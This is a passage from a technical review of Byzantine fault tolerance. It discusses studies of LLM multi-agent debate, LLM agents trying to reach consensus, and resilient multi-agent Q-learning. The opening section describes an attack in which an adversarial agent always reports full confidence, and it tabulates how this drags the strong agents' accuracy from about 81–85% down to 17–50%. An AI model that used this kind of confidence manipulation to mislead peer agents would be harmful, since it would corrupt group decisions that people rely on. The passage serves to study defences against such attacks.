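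Lee and colleagues compared this method with one that relies on the confidence each sender reports. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones and an adversary that always reported full confidence. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after a discussion in which every agent could message every other.

| Test | Method | Strong agents | Weak agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 100 problems | Reported confidence | 81 → 50 | 23 → 49 |
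| Mathematics, 100 problems | Own scoring | 81 → 78 | 26 → 34 |
| Common sense, 30 questions | Reported confidence | 85 → 17 | 72 → 17 |
| Common sense, 30 questions | Own scoring | 83 → 82 | 77 → 80 |

The new method protected the strong agents but did not improve them. After the discussion, a majority vote of the honest agents reached 78% in mathematics, slightly less than a strong agent had achieved alone. The comparison also favours the new method, because the attack exploits the one thing that the rival method assumes without checking. The discussion also requires many model calls, n(1 + 2T) for n agents and T rounds. Seven agents would need 49 calls for three rounds, compared with seven if each answered without discussion.

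Lee and colleagues require an (F + 1)-robust network, but this does not guarantee, as they conclude, that the reliable agents stay connected to one another after filtering. The lemma they cite guarantees only that some agent can still reach all the others, and that agent may be Byzantine. For example, in a complete network of seven agents with F = 3, a reliable agent would drop the answers of its three reliable peers and keep three false ones if it scored its peers' answers below its own and the false ones above. The protection therefore comes mainly from the model's ability to recognise a wrong answer, much as a server with clean data can judge each gradient separately.

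Their definition of "Byzantine" is also wider than usual. It includes agents that follow the protocol but give wrong answers, so the two weak agents count toward F. In detection, a sensor that makes such errors still counts as honest, and its error rate is part of the model.

Every setting in the 2020 survey assumes that honest nodes carry out the algorithm correctly, which language models may not do. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with its own number and had no stake in the result. A run succeeded if all honest agents agreed on a number that one of them had started with. Without Byzantine agents, 41.6% of runs succeeded. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. For the larger of the two models, leaving out a warning that Byzantine agents might be present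 raised the success rate from 59.1% to 75.4%.

Byzantine agents lowered the success rate further, mostly because the groups failed to finish within 50 rounds. They seldom settled on an invalid number. The stopping rule explains part of this, because two thirds of all agents had to vote to stop. With eight honest agents and four Byzantine ones, that meant eight votes, so if the Byzantine agents never voted to stop, one honest agent could block the decision by not voting to stop. The experiment used models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so its success rates may not apply to the best models of late 2026, which are far stronger. A more general problem is that a fault-tolerance proof does not apply if honest nodes don't follow the protocol. One remedy would be to let the models propose values and have ordinary code handle the agreement.

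The 2020 framework's layout categories and its collecting and screening steps fit these systems, but its task categories do not, because the systems combine features of several tasks. The agents try to find the truth, as in detection, but they use a method borrowed from consensus and judge messages as some learning methods do.

### Multi-agent reinforcement learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in a shared environment, and each sees only its own costs or rewards. They want to learn the actions that are best for the group on average. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, start from a method in which each agent estimates the long-run cost Q of taking a given action in a given state:

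Qᵢ ← Qᵢ − β Σⱼ (Qᵢ − Qⱼ) + α (cᵢ + γ Q′ᵢ − Qᵢ)

The sum covers agent i's neighbours, cᵢ is the cost it has just incurred, Q′ᵢ is its lowest estimate for the next state, and γ < 1 discounts future costs. The update has the same form as the consensus + innovations rule from estimation.

Earlier work made the method resilient by trimming extreme estimates from neighbours, but trimming guarantees only a result near the optimum. Lee and Panagou explain that trimming makes communication one-sided, because one agent may drop a neighbour's estimate while the neighbour still uses that agent's. If two agents holding 0 and 8 average with each other, both reach 4 and the mean stays at 4. If only the agent holding 0 averages, it moves to 4 while the other stays at 8, and the mean rises to 6.

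Their alternative checks messages by repetition. Each agent sends its estimate to its neighbours and then relays the estimates it received. An agent accepts a value attributed to agent k only if at least 3F + 1 copies agree, where F is the number of links an attacker can corrupt in each round of messages. In the first round, F corrupted links can mislead up to 2F agents, one at each end of each link. In the second, the attacker can corrupt F more copies. At most 3F copies are false, so any value with 3F + 1 copies must be genuine.

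If the network has enough such routes, every agent converges to the exact optimum. Checking this condition takes polynomial time, an advantage over r-robustness. The approach also requires more traffic, which can grow with the square of the number of neighbours. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends it to methods in which agents also adjust their own policies, and tests it on robots that must move into formation.

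This work fits naturally in the peer-to-peer half of the 2020 frame, which already builds learning on consensus. But that frame describes attackers by the nodes they control, whereas here every agent is honest and the attackers control only links. The exact result depends on this weaker attacker. If an agent could lie about its own costs, its neighbours would relay the lie faithfully and all the copies would agree, so comparing them would not expose it.
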